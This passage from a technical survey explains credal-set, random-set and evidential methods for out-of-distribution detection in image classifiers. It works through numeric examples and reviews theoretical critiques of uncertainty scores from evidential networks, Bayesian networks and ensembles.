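Wang and colleagues give an example with three weather forecasters. The first gives sun a probability of 0.6, and rain and cloud 0.2 each. The second gives cloud 0.7, sun 0.2 and rain 0.1. The third gives rain 0.7, cloud 0.2 and sun 0.1. The lowest and highest probabilities for each outcome form its interval, which is 0.1 to 0.7 for rain, 0.1 to 0.6 for sun and 0.2 to 0.7 for cloud. Averaging the forecasts would give 0.33 for rain, 0.30 for sun and 0.37 for cloud, and hide how strongly the forecasters disagree. This worries Wang and colleagues because most papers average only a handful of predictions, and the average can be confidently wrong when only a minority of those predictions favour the correct class.

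The classifier must still output one class. To get a single probability vector from the three intervals, the wrapper moves every class the same fraction of the way from its lower to its upper bound, using the fraction that makes the total equal 1. The midpoints would not form a probability vector because they add up to 1.2. Here the fraction is 0.375, and the resulting "intersection probability" is (0.325, 0.2875, 0.3875). Both this vector and the plain average predict cloud.

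Credal ensembling also starts from an ordinary ensemble but draws a tighter boundary. In the version that Hofman and colleagues implemented, the method has three steps:

1. Average the members' predictions to get a representative vector.
2. Order the members by their distance from it and discard the farthest fraction $\alpha$.
3. Take the convex hull of the rest, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

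The hull always lies inside the wrapper's set. In the weather example, the wrapper's set contains (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), but no weighted average of the three forecasts equals that vector. With only two classes, the sets are identical.

Discarding outliers keeps one erratic network from inflating every set, but it can also remove the disagreement that signals an OOD input. In the earlier ensemble of ten, nine members output (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and one outputs (0.05, 0.90, 0.05). With $\alpha = 0.1$, the method drops that one member, and the credal set shrinks to a single point. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) and Hofman and colleagues both set $\alpha$ to 0 in their OOD detection tests because earlier work had found that value best, so these tests don't use the filter that distinguishes the method.

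The credal BNN addresses a different problem, the choice of prior. In *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning*, Caprio, Dutta and colleagues (2023) argue that using one prior and one likelihood in a BNN implicitly assumes perfect knowledge of both. They instead train one BNN for each combination of several weight priors and, optionally, several network architectures. The priors they suggest include Gaussians with negative, zero and positive means and variances of 3 and 7. For a new input, each BNN gives one averaged prediction, and the credal set is the convex hull of these predictions.

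Three priors and two architectures already require six BNNs, and Caprio and colleagues acknowledge that this is the bottleneck. They consider two to five priors and likelihoods usually sufficient. Hofman and colleagues used ten priors centred on zero, with standard deviations from 0.1 to 3.0 on CIFAR-10. They chose these values themselves because the original paper lists no prior settings and its code repository is empty. They also averaged 20 weight draws within each BNN before building the set. The set therefore reflects disagreement between priors but not the disagreement between draws that mutual information (MI) measures.

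### Training the members to differ

A credal set made from an ordinary ensemble can only be as informative as the members' disagreement. Löhr and colleagues object that ordinary training makes the members cluster around the best-fitting model, so they cover few of the plausible alternatives. They define plausibility through relative likelihood. The likelihood $L(h)$ of a model $h$ is the product of the probabilities it gives to the training labels, and

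$$\gamma(h) = \frac{L(h)}{L(h^{\mathrm{ML}})}$$

compares it with that of the best-fitting model $h^{\mathrm{ML}}$. A model is plausible if $\gamma(h)$ is at least some threshold $\alpha$ (unrelated to the fraction in credal ensembling).

If a fair coin gives six heads in ten tosses, the best-fitting probability of heads is 0.6, and the true value of 0.5 has a relative likelihood of 0.82. Lowering the threshold on relative likelihood from 0.9 to 0.8 widens the set enough to include the true value.

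Nobody can list all the plausible neural networks, so Löhr and colleagues train an ensemble. They first train a reference network to stand in for the best-fitting model. They then train the other members, stopping each one early when it reaches its own target relative likelihood. In an ensemble of five with $\alpha = 0.8$, the other four members stop at 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. At test time, the members' lowest and highest probabilities for each class define the credal set, as in the wrapper.

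Before training, they also set one bias in each member's last layer to 100, so that the member gives nearly all its probability to one class. With ten members and ten classes, each class has one such member, so the initial credal set covers every possible probability vector, and training shrinks it. With ten members and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, only ten classes could have such a member. A second weakness is that a bias applies to every input, so if training corrects the initial predictions by reducing the bias itself, the initial disagreement disappears on unfamiliar images too.

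For OOD detection, Löhr and colleagues got their best results with $\alpha = 1$. All members are then trained to reach the reference network's likelihood, so they no longer span the range of plausibility that motivates the method. This makes the method close to a credal wrapper around an ensemble with unusual starting weights. The later paper *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) keeps the relative-likelihood definition but derives the intervals without retraining an ensemble, because retraining one would take too much compute for large models.

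Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* that disagreement in the relative-likelihood ensemble, the wrapper and credal ensembling mainly reflects the randomness of training. Their alternative, CreDRO, trains each ensemble member under a different assumption about how far future data will depart from the training data.

The underlying technique, distributionally robust optimization, minimises the loss on the worst reweighting of the training data within some limit. If no example may count more than $1/\delta$ times its normal weight, the worst case puts all the weight on the fraction $\delta$ with the highest losses. CreDRO approximates this by training each member on only that fraction of each batch, with a different $\delta$ for each member. In an ensemble of five with batches of 128 images, $\delta$ ranges from 0.5 to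 1, so the members learn from the hardest 64, 80, 96, 112 and 128 images. Values of $\delta$ below 0.5 can make training unstable. The members are otherwise ordinary networks, and CreDRO turns their predictions into intervals just as the wrapper does.

The method assumes that hard training examples resemble the inputs the classifier will see after a future shift. That is plausible if the hard examples belong to a minority group, such as images from an unusual scanner, that will be more common in deployment. It is less obviously true when a classifier of animals and vehicles receives an image of a house number. Some hard examples may also be mislabelled. Wang and colleagues argue that mislabelled images produce erratic losses and so should not dominate the selection for long.

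### Networks that predict the intervals

A network can also output the intervals itself. In a credal-set network, which Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, in *Credal Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification*, introduced, the last layer has two outputs per class. One is the midpoint $m_k$ of an interval of logits, and the other is its half-length $h_k$, which cannot be negative. A modified softmax turns these into probability bounds:

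$$\underline{p}_k = \frac{e^{m_k - h_k}}{e^{m_k - h_k} + \sum_{j \ne k} e^{m_j}}, \qquad \overline{p}_k = \frac{e^{m_k + h_k}}{e^{m_k + h_k} + \sum_{j \ne k} e^{m_j}}$$

With three classes, midpoints (3, 0, 0) and half-lengths of 1, the first class has a probability interval of 0.79 to 0.96. If the half-lengths are zero, the formulas reduce to ordinary softmax and give the single value 0.91.

The training loss has two cross-entropy terms. The first uses the upper bound on the correct class's probability and covers every example. The second uses the lower bound and covers only the hardest fraction $\delta$ of each batch. Wang and colleagues call the upper bound optimistic, because using it assumes that new data will follow the training distribution, and the lower bound pessimistic.

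Selecting hard examples keeps the intervals from collapsing. Widening an interval raises its upper bound and lowers its lower bound. The higher upper bound reduces the first part of the loss, but the lower bound's drop increases the second part by more. If both parts applied to every example, training would therefore favour narrow intervals, and Wang and colleagues observed that the bounds collapse to single values at $\delta = 1$. However, Löhr and colleagues report that these networks come close to single-point predictions even at the usual settings.

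The width of the final interval also depends on the midpoints. If the first midpoint in the example rises from 3 to 10 while the half-lengths stay at 1, its interval narrows to a width of less than 0.001. An unfamiliar image that produces one very large logit therefore gets a tiny credal set, so the classifier is overconfident in the same way as softmax.

A credal deep ensemble trains several of these networks and averages their lower bounds and their upper bounds. The size of the resulting set depends on the interval widths that the networks predict, and disagreement between networks does not add to it as it does in the wrapper. Suppose that, with two classes, one network gives the first class an interval from 0.85 to 0.95 and another gives it 0.05 to 0.15. The averaged interval runs from 0.45 to 0.55, which is no wider than either original. Taking the lowest and highest bounds instead would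 give 0.05 to 0.95.

### Random-set networks

*Random-Set Neural Networks* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2023) illustrates random sets with a die whose faces 1 and 2 are covered. One roll in three shows a covered face, and the observer then learns only that the result is a 1 or a 2. The observation gives no basis for dividing the probability of one third between the two faces, so that probability belongs to the set {1, 2} as a whole and is called the set's mass.

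The belief in a set $A$ adds up the masses of $A$ and of all the sets inside it:

$$\mathrm{Bel}(A) = \sum_{B \subseteq A} m(B), \qquad m(A) = \sum_{B \subseteq A} (-1)^{|A \setminus B|}\, \mathrm{Bel}(B)$$

The second formula, the Möbius inversion, recovers the masses from the beliefs. The paper's example has three classes, with a mass of 0.5 on $\{c_1\}$, 0.1 on $\{c_3\}$ and 0.4 on $\{c_1, c_2\}$. The belief in $\{c_1, c_2\}$ is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, and the belief in $\{c_2, c_3\}$ is 0.1.

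Belief is a lower limit on probability, so the beliefs define a credal set, which contains every distribution that gives each set of classes a probability at least equal to its belief. The mass of 0.4 could go entirely to $c_1$, entirely to $c_2$, or be split between them in any proportion. The pignistic probability divides the mass of each set equally among its classes. It lies at the centre of the credal set, and the classifier uses it as its prediction.

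| Class | Lowest probability | Highest probability | Pignistic probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c_1$ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| $c_2$ | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| $c_3$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A random-set neural network (RS-NN) outputs a belief for each set of classes. Ten classes have 1,024 subsets, which is manageable, but 100 classes have about $10^{30}$. Manchingal and colleagues therefore keep the single classes and add a limited number of larger sets (20 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 3,000 for ImageNet). To choose the larger sets, they take image features from a trained network, compress them to three dimensions, and fit an ellipsoid around each class. They select the sets of classes whose ellipsoids overlap most. Classes with similar features, as cats and dogs might have, can therefore share a set.

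For training, the target belief is 1 for every set that contains the correct class and 0 for every other set. With $b_A$ for the target, $\hat b_A$ for the output and $\mathcal{O}$ for the collection of sets in use, the main loss is

$$-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{O}|}\sum_{A \in \mathcal{O}} \Big[\, b_A \log \hat b_A + (1 - b_A)\log(1 - \hat b_A) \Big]$$

Two small penalties discourage negative masses and a total mass above 1. If the outputs still do not form a valid belief function, Manchingal and colleagues set negative masses to zero and assign any leftover mass to the set of all classes.

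This loss is lowest on average when each output equals the probability that the label lies in the corresponding set. For the pen stroke that half of all readers call a 1 and half call a 7, the best outputs are 0.5 for {1}, 0.5 for {7} and 1 for {1, 7}, which leaves {1, 7} with a mass of zero. The credal set is then a single point, as it should be for an image that is ambiguous but well understood. The mass on {1, 7} is positive only if the output for {1, 7} exceeds the sum of the other two. Outputs of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9, for example, leave a mass of 0.3. The network computes the outputs separately, so they may well be inconsistent on an unfamiliar image. But the loss doesn't train them to be, and the sum could instead exceed the output for {1, 7}, producing a negative mass, which the correction removes.

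Manchingal and colleagues propose two scores. The first is the credal width, the highest minus the lowest probability of the predicted class, which is 0.4 in the example. The second is the entropy of the pignistic probability, which is 1.16 bits. Only the width preserves the distinction that motivated the use of sets. With three classes, a mass of one third on each single class and a mass of 1 on the set of all three both give every class a pignistic probability of one third. The entropy is therefore 1.58 bits in both cases, while the width is 0 in the first and 1 in the second.

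### From a set to a score

In her thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) notes that different families of classifier come with different uncertainty measures, which makes them hard to compare. Credal classifiers alone have several. The most common is the entropy difference:

$$\max_{p \in \mathcal{C}} H(p) - \min_{p \in \mathcal{C}} H(p)$$

The lowest entropy in the set represents aleatoric uncertainty, the highest represents total uncertainty, and the difference represents epistemic uncertainty. The lowest value always occurs at a corner of the set, but the highest can lie inside, so software has to search for it. On CIFAR-10 test images with ensembles of five, Wang, Faza and colleagues timed this step at 124 seconds for the wrapper's sets and 308 seconds for convex hulls, compared with about 2 seconds for running the networks. For problems with many classes, the wrapper merges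 all but the most probable classes into one before computing the entropies.

The entropy difference can stay the same when the set grows. Suppose there are two classes and the probability of the first lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The highest entropy is 1 bit and the lowest is 0.47, so the score is 0.53. Doubling the interval's width, so that it runs from 0.1 to 0.9, leaves the score at 0.53 because the highest and lowest entropies do not change.

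The generalized Hartley measure (GH) avoids this by working with masses. Wang and colleagues, in their comparison of set-based and distribution-based representations, compute it from the intervals in three steps. First, they find the lowest probability that any distribution in the credal set gives to each set of classes $A$:

$$\underline{P}(A) = \max\Big(\sum_{k \in A} \underline{p}_k,\ \ 1 - \sum_{k \notin A} \overline{p}_k\Big)$$

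They then apply the Möbius inversion, with $\underline{P}$ in place of belief, to get a mass $m(A)$ for each set. Finally, they weight each mass by the logarithm of the number of classes in the set:

$$\mathrm{GH} = \sum_{A} m(A)\, \log_2 |A|$$

Mass on a single class adds nothing, since $\log_2 1 = 0$, and mass on larger sets adds more. The sum runs over all $2^K$ subsets of the $K$ classes, which is far too many for CIFAR-100, and computing the masses requires the lower probability of each subset. An RS-NN produces masses directly and only for the sets in its budget, so the same sum would take little compute.

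Maximum mean imprecision is the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any set of classes:

$$\max_{A}\ \big[\, \overline{P}(A) - \underline{P}(A) \,\big]$$

The upper probability of $A$ is 1 minus the lower probability of all the other classes together. With two classes, GH and maximum mean imprecision equal the length of the interval, so in the example above they rise from 0.4 to 0.8.

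In the earlier example of ten members, nine output (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and one outputs (0.05, 0.90, 0.05). The wrapper's intervals are [0.05, 0.90], [0.05, 0.90] and [0.05, 0.05]. The highest entropy in the set is 1.24 bits, at (0.475, 0.475, 0.05), and the lowest is 0.57 bits, at either of the two distinct member outputs, so the entropy difference is 0.67 bits.

GH is calculated from lower probabilities. Each single class has a lower probability of 0.05, and the first two classes together have 0.95, because the third never gets more than 0.05. The mass on the pair is therefore 0.95 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.85. No other set of two or three classes has any mass, so GH is 0.85. The table shows the other cases, including the one where all members are less confident.

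| Outputs of the ten members | MI (bits) | Entropy difference (bits) | GH (bits) | Maximum mean imprecision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), one (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Five (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), five (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Nine (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), one (0.20, 0.60, 0.20) | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| All ten (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
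| All ten (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The credal scores are the same for the nine-to-one split as for the even split, because the intervals depend only on the highest and lowest probabilities that the networks give each class. The scores can therefore flag a strange image when only one network in ten gives a different prediction, but they can also flag familiar images when one network is erratic. Adding networks can widen the intervals but never narrow them, so scores from ensembles of different sizes are not directly comparable.

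When the members become less confident, the entropy difference falls by more than three quarters, about as much as MI. GH and maximum mean imprecision fall by about half, because here they depend only on the width of the intervals. Manchingal similarly found that on CIFAR-10, entropy was closely related to the classifier's confidence, while non-specificity, which GH measures, was almost unrelated to it. If networks become less confident on unfamiliar inputs, GH should lose less of the signal than the entropy difference or MI.

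In the last two rows, all the scores are zero. When every member gives the same output, the wrapper's set is a single point, whether that output is a confident label or an even spread over the classes. Credal ensembling, credal BNNs, relative-likelihood ensembles and CreDRO have the same limitation as MI, because they also build the set from differences between predictions. Training the members to differ can make identical outputs rarer, but no score computed from the set can detect ignorance that all the members share.

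Credal-set networks and RS-NNs can avoid the blind spot in principle. A credal-set network with three equal midpoints and half-lengths of 2 gives every class a probability interval from 0.06 to 0.79, and an RS-NN can leave its mass on a large set of classes. But neither is trained on unfamiliar images, so whether they produce wide sets for such images depends on how they extrapolate.

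## What theory says about these scores on unfamiliar inputs

Of the classifiers described so far, only prior networks are trained on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Yet most theoretical criticism of evidential classifiers concerns in-distribution (ID) inputs, where the reported uncertainty does not measure a lack of data. The criticism of Bayesian neural networks (BNNs) and ensembles concerns their behaviour away from the training data, which matters more for OOD detection.

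### What labels can reveal

A network can learn that a coin lands heads 60% of the time because each toss is a sample from that probability. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, point out that a network cannot learn a Dirichlet distribution in the same way. It would need samples from that distribution, which means many different probability vectors for the same input, but each input has only one true vector.

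Evidential training compares a whole Dirichlet with a single label. The simplest such loss averages an ordinary loss over probability vectors drawn from the Dirichlet. For the usual convex losses, this average is never lower than the loss at the mean vector, so spreading out the Dirichlet never reduces the loss. After six heads in ten coin tosses, the best output puts all its mass on a heads probability of 0.6, and the same is true after six million heads in ten million tosses.

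The KL penalty discourages such certainty, but its influence does not fade as data accumulate, because the evidential loss adds it for every training example. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the prior counts only once, so more data outweigh it. Bengs and colleagues required that expected uncertainty fall with more data and vanish in the limit. They presented proofs that a small penalty weight $\lambda$ violates the first condition and a large one violates the second.

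Shen and colleagues found an error in both proofs, which give a distribution concentrated on a single point a differential entropy of 0. The correct value is minus infinity, so the penalty for complete certainty is infinite at any positive weight $\lambda$. Complete certainty therefore can't be optimal at small weights, and the theorem about them fails. The claim that uncertainty doesn't vanish at large weights still holds, and it extends to every positive weight.

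The simulation by Bengs and colleagues is weaker support than it looks. They computed the loss-minimising distribution for 10 to 100,000 tosses of a fair coin. At $\lambda = 1$, its entropy fell from 9.6 to 3.2 bits as the number of tosses grew, compared with 9.97 bits for the uniform distribution. For $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 10, the entropy depends almost entirely on the number of tosses divided by $\lambda$. This is expected if the penalty was applied once to the whole dataset, since a penalty on every toss would leave the spread roughly constant. The simulation does show how strongly $\lambda$ affects the reported uncertainty.

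Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman returned to the problem in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023). A proper scoring rule is a loss that is lowest on average when the prediction equals the true distribution. They concluded that virtually no such rule exists for distributions over probabilities, even if there is a true distribution over probabilities to predict. To see the difficulty, suppose one bag holds only fair coins and another holds equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins. If someone repeatedly draws a coin, tosses it once and puts it back, both bags give heads half the time, so the tosses cannot distinguish them.

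Shen and colleagues reply that this result covers only losses computed from labels. A network trained to imitate an ensemble receives the members' probability vectors, which would distinguish the two bags.

### The fixed target of evidential training

Shen and colleagues also derived what an evidential network learns when training succeeds completely. The derivation is simplest for the logarithmic loss with a penalty on all classes. Let $\nu = 1/\lambda$, and let $\eta_k$ be the true probability of class $k$ given the input.

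1. Divide the loss by $\lambda$, which does not move its minimum. For an example with label $y$, the loss is then
$$\mathbb{E}_{p \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\left[-\nu \ln p_y\right] + \mathrm{KL}\left[\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\right]$$
2. Combine the two terms. Multiplying the flat Dirichlet by $p_y^{\nu}$ and rescaling gives another Dirichlet, with parameter $1+\nu$ for the labelled class and 1 for the others. Up to a constant, the loss is the KL divergence of the output from this Dirichlet.
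3. Average over the labels that the input could have. Class $k$ appears with probability $\eta_k$, so its parameter in the combined target is $1 + \nu\eta_k$.
4. A KL divergence is lowest when the two distributions are equal, so the best output is
$$\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{\eta_k}{\lambda}$$

The target is the flat prior plus $1/\lambda$ times the true label probabilities $\eta_k$. Bayesian updating from the same prior on $N$ labels for one input would give expected parameters of $1 + N\eta_k$, so the evidential network has $1/\lambda$ where $N$ should be. More training data improve its estimate of $\eta_k$, but $S$ stays at $K + 1/\lambda$.

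The result assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to minimise the loss fully. It applies to posterior networks and to the in-distribution part of the later prior networks. The 2018 squared-error loss also has a fixed target, though the target has no simple formula. Shen and colleagues analysed a version of that loss that penalises every class, whereas the original penalty exempts the correct class.

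The formula also affects aleatoric uncertainty, which the Dirichlet framework measures as the average entropy of probability vectors drawn from the Dirichlet distribution. For two equally likely labels, the true value is 1 bit. The target gives 0.80 bits at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.99 bits at $\lambda = 0.01$, so the training setting $\lambda$ changes a quantity that should depend only on the input.

In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) define what the spread should be using a reference distribution. This is the distribution of predictions an ordinary classifier would make for the input if it were retrained many times, each time on a newly drawn training set of the same size. They prove that evidential training does not in general recover this distribution.

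For a two-class input with even odds and $\lambda = 0.01$, the target Dirichlet gives the first class's probability a standard deviation of about 0.05. An estimate of that probability from 100 labels for the input would have the same standard deviation, but with 10,000 labels it would fall to 0.005. The evidential spread could therefore match the reference at 100 labels, but would be ten times too wide at 10,000.

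None of this rules out good detection. Jürgens and colleagues note that OOD detection needs only relative uncertainty, since AUROC depends on the order of the scores. A network that gave every ID input the same total evidence and every OOD input less would be a perfect detector, even if its uncertainty never shrank with more data. The theorem determines the network's output only where there are training data.

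### Shen's experiments

Shen and colleagues trained several evidential networks on image datasets of increasing size and measured the average mutual information (MI) on held-out ID images. Accuracy rose with the amount of data while MI stayed almost constant, as the derivation predicts.

They also varied the penalty weight from 0.0001 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and averaged AUROC over four OOD sets: house numbers, clothing, Tiny ImageNet and corrupted test images. Smaller weights always gave better detection. The final weight of 1 that Hofman and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 is ten times the largest weight they tested.

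In a third experiment, Shen and colleagues compared networks trained on labels with networks trained to imitate other models (distillation). One distilled network learned from an ensemble of 100 networks, and another from 100 passes of MC dropout. The table gives the average AUROC over the four OOD sets, using MI as the score.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential, 2018 loss | 0.93 | 0.67 |
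| Evidential, logarithmic loss with penalty on all classes | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Distilled from an ensemble | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Distilled from MC dropout | 0.88 | 0.59 |

Distilling an ensemble helped on CIFAR-100 but made little difference on CIFAR-10, and distilling MC dropout gave worse results than training on labels. Shen and colleagues also proposed a student that learns from 100 networks, each trained on a random 80% of the data. This student reached 0.95 on CIFAR-10, and its uncertainty fell as the training set grew. The comparison does not include the original ensembles, so it does not show how much distillation reduces detection performance.

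### Evidential classifiers as energy-based detectors

If the theory gives evidential uncertainty no statistical meaning, the good AUROC on CIFAR-10 needs another explanation. Shen and colleagues find it in energy-based OOD detection, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020 without any Dirichlet distribution. The energy of an input is

$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_{k} e^{z_k}$$

where $z_k$ are the classifier's logits. Training can push energy below one threshold for ID inputs and above another for OOD inputs. If an evidential classifier sets $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$, the sum is $S$ and the energy is $-\ln S$. Ranking inputs by $K/S$ is then the same as ranking them by energy, and both give the same AUROC.

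Energy preserves information that softmax discards. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of (4, 1, 0) and (1, −2, −3) both give the first class a probability of 0.94. Their energies are −4.07 and −1.07, so an energy-based detector would treat the second input as less familiar. The fixed target encourages low energy on ID inputs, and with a smaller $\lambda$, the energy must be lower to meet that target. That would explain why reducing $\lambda$ improved detection.

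To test this reading, Shen and colleagues replaced the KL objective with the squared error between the logarithms of the network's parameters and those of a fixed target. OOD detection stayed about as good, which suggests that a large total for ID inputs matters more than the Bayesian justification of the loss. But only OOD training data would directly lower the total for other inputs, and most evidential classifiers are trained without it.

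Posterior networks should avoid this weakness, because their evidence comes from a density model. Shen and colleagues trained one with a two-dimensional feature space so they could inspect its features. The density model correctly assigned high uncertainty to empty regions of that space, but the encoder placed OOD images among the ID images. A later variant with one density model for all classes had an AUROC of only 0.18 on house numbers when scored by MI, which means it usually ranked them as more familiar than the CIFAR-10 test images. Its AUROC was 0.67 when scored by differential entropy.

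Shen and colleagues accept evidential classifiers as efficient OOD detectors but object to reading their scores as epistemic uncertainty. Meinert and colleagues, who studied evidential regression, defend the approach in a similar way. According to *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis, 2026), they think practitioners should treat evidential learning as a useful heuristic and a reasonable proxy for uncertainty. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis take the same position on their own model of clicks on search results. They show that its likelihood is highest when all the probability is on single points, but still find its uncertainty informative on unseen data. Since the theory offers no guarantee, a heuristic needs to be tested on inputs like those it will meet before it is trusted.

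### Bayesian networks and ensembles away from the data

BNNs have a sounder definition of epistemic uncertainty, because their posterior narrows as data accumulate. But OOD detection also requires plausible networks to agree on ID inputs and disagree on OOD inputs. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, argue that Bayes' rule does not guarantee the disagreement on OOD inputs.

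Their simplest example has a model class with only two functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ at every input. Once $g$ is known from the data to be the correct one, no uncertainty remains for any input, however far it lies from the training data. Neural networks are much more flexible, but how the functions that fit the training data behave away from that data depends on the prior.

To separate the effect of the prior from errors of approximation, D'Angelo and Henning studied infinitely wide networks. With a suitable prior over weights, such a network is equivalent to a Gaussian process, for which exact inference is possible in regression. A kernel $k(x, x')$ describes how strongly the prior links the function's values at two inputs. The posterior variance at a new input $x_*$ has the form

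$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - \sum_i \beta_i(x_*)\, k(x_*, x_i)$$

where the sum runs over the training inputs and the weights $\beta_i$ depend on the data. With the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, the first term is constant and the second falls off with distance from the training inputs. Uncertainty is then roughly a constant minus an estimate of the data density. For a single noise-free training point and a length scale of 1, the variance is 0 at the point, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and almost 1 at a distance of 3.

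The kernel of an ordinary ReLU network has neither property. Its prior variance varies between inputs, and the covariance between two inputs does not simply depend on the distance between them. On a two-dimensional toy problem, D'Angelo and Henning found that exact inference with this kernel gave uncertainty that tracked the data poorly. They saw similar behavior in finite networks when they sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is accurate but computationally demanding. Better approximate inference would therefore not fix this. Networks with cosine activations behaved much like the RBF kernel, so the choice of architecture can help.

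The prior over weights also affects uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. In a one-dimensional regression, two priors fitted the data well but gave very different uncertainty outside it. In a test on pairs of MNIST digits, an infinitely wide ReLU network was much more uncertain about one ID digit than about one picture of clothing. This extreme example does not measure average performance, but it shows that even exact inference can assign more uncertainty to an ID input than to an OOD one.

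Choosing the prior for detection can also reduce accuracy. On data with a known periodic pattern, a periodic kernel had a test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the RBF kernel. The periodic kernel did better because it extended the pattern beyond the training range, but its uncertainty stayed low there too. When a prior justifies confident extrapolation, a detector can't use uncertainty to recognize unfamiliar inputs. The RBF kernel is also harder to rely on for images, because density estimates of this kind deteriorate in high dimensions.

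More ID training data can weaken the signal further. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) applied a Laplace approximation to the last layer of a classifier that used fixed features from an ImageNet network to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the posterior contracted and detection worsened towards the level of a single network.

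It is uncertain how far this extends to deep ensembles. In a last-layer model, enough data determine every uncertain weight, and therefore the predictions for all inputs. In a deep network, many weight settings can fit the same data and extrapolate differently, so ensemble members might continue to disagree on OOD inputs. Shen and colleagues assume that they do when recommending that ensembles be distilled. This assumption is plausible for networks with different starting weights, but nobody has derived it from the training procedure.

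An ensemble's size also limits its score. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) show in *Position* that disagreement among $M$ members can add at most $\log M$ to the entropy, so MI cannot exceed 2.32 bits for five members, however strange the input. This cap need not hurt detection, because AUROC would still be perfect if ID inputs scored near zero and OOD inputs near one bit. It mainly prevents the score from distinguishing moderately unfamiliar inputs from extremely unfamiliar ones when the members already disagree completely.

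Their test of a five-member ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 raises a more direct concern. On a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% house numbers, MI was not systematically higher for the house numbers. MI also rose with aleatoric uncertainty, so the two components did not separate as cleanly as the formula implies. The test covers one ensemble and one pair of datasets, so the result needs to be weighed against broader benchmarks.

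### Credal sets from a few members

Credal sets built from an ensemble rely on disagreement among its members to detect OOD inputs, just as the ensemble does. Suppose each member independently has a 10% chance of giving a clearly different prediction for some OOD image. The chance that no member does so is 59% with five members and 35% with ten. In those cases the credal wrapper's set stays small and the detector misses the image. Real members share data and architecture, so their errors are probably correlated, which makes a miss more likely.

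Unlike MI, the entropy difference is not capped at $\log M$. If one of two members is certain of the first of ten classes and the other spreads its probability evenly, MI is 0.76 bits, out of a maximum of 1 bit for two members. The wrapper's set contains both predictions, so its entropy difference is 3.32 bits. A credal score can therefore be much higher for the same disagreement, which helps only if ID inputs do not also get such high scores.

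Networks that output a credal set directly do not need disagreement between models, but they face the problem that Bengs and colleagues raised for Dirichlet outputs. The labels they are trained on do not specify how wide an interval should be.

### Uncertainty about the label and about the input

Li and colleagues make a broader objection that applies even if a classifier's uncertainty about its labels is perfect. The classifier predicts which known class an input belongs to, but OOD detection means determining whether the input came from the training distribution. The classifier can be uncertain about an ID image that is hard to label and confident about an OOD image that is easy to assign to a wrong class.

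Li and colleagues tested the first case with ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes, so they are ID but have more than one correct label. Scores based on the logits, such as softmax entropy, were much higher for these photographs than for other ID images. The scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from unseen classes, with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

For the second case, they used striped patterns from a collection of textures. Networks trained on ImageNet were about as confident on these patterns as on ID images, and AUROC was close to chance. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, logit-based scores also accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average across 14 models and several OOD sets.

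These experiments used scores from single networks, so they do not directly test MI, vacuity or credal scores. An idealised example with three classes shows which part of the objection also applies to them. The example supposes that every ensemble member outputs the true label probabilities for ID inputs, that an evidential network reaches its fixed target with $\lambda = 0.1$, and that an OOD image has the same features as a clear image of the first class.

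| Input | Softmax entropy (bits) | MI and entropy difference (bits) | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear ID image, label probabilities (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Ambiguous ID image, label probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.23 |
| OOD image that resembles the first class | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |

Softmax entropy wrongly flags the ambiguous image as OOD. The other scores do not, which is the advantage that evidential, Bayesian and credal methods are meant to have. But the correlation that Aldomà and colleagues found between MI and aleatoric uncertainty suggests that real ensembles only partly achieve it. The OOD image produces the same outputs as the clear ID image, so no score computed from those outputs can separate the two.

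This second failure can happen because training does not push a classifier to learn features that its task does not require. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its features for cats and dogs overlapped heavily, and a detector that measured distance in feature space had an AUROC of 0.54. The problem remains in larger networks, although they learn richer features. Using the features of a very large pretrained model, they also trained a linear classifier on labelled examples to separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD. Its AUROC was still more than 5 percentage points below perfect. A nonlinear classifier might do better, but a detector without OOD examples has a harder task than either classifier.

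### Modelling the inputs

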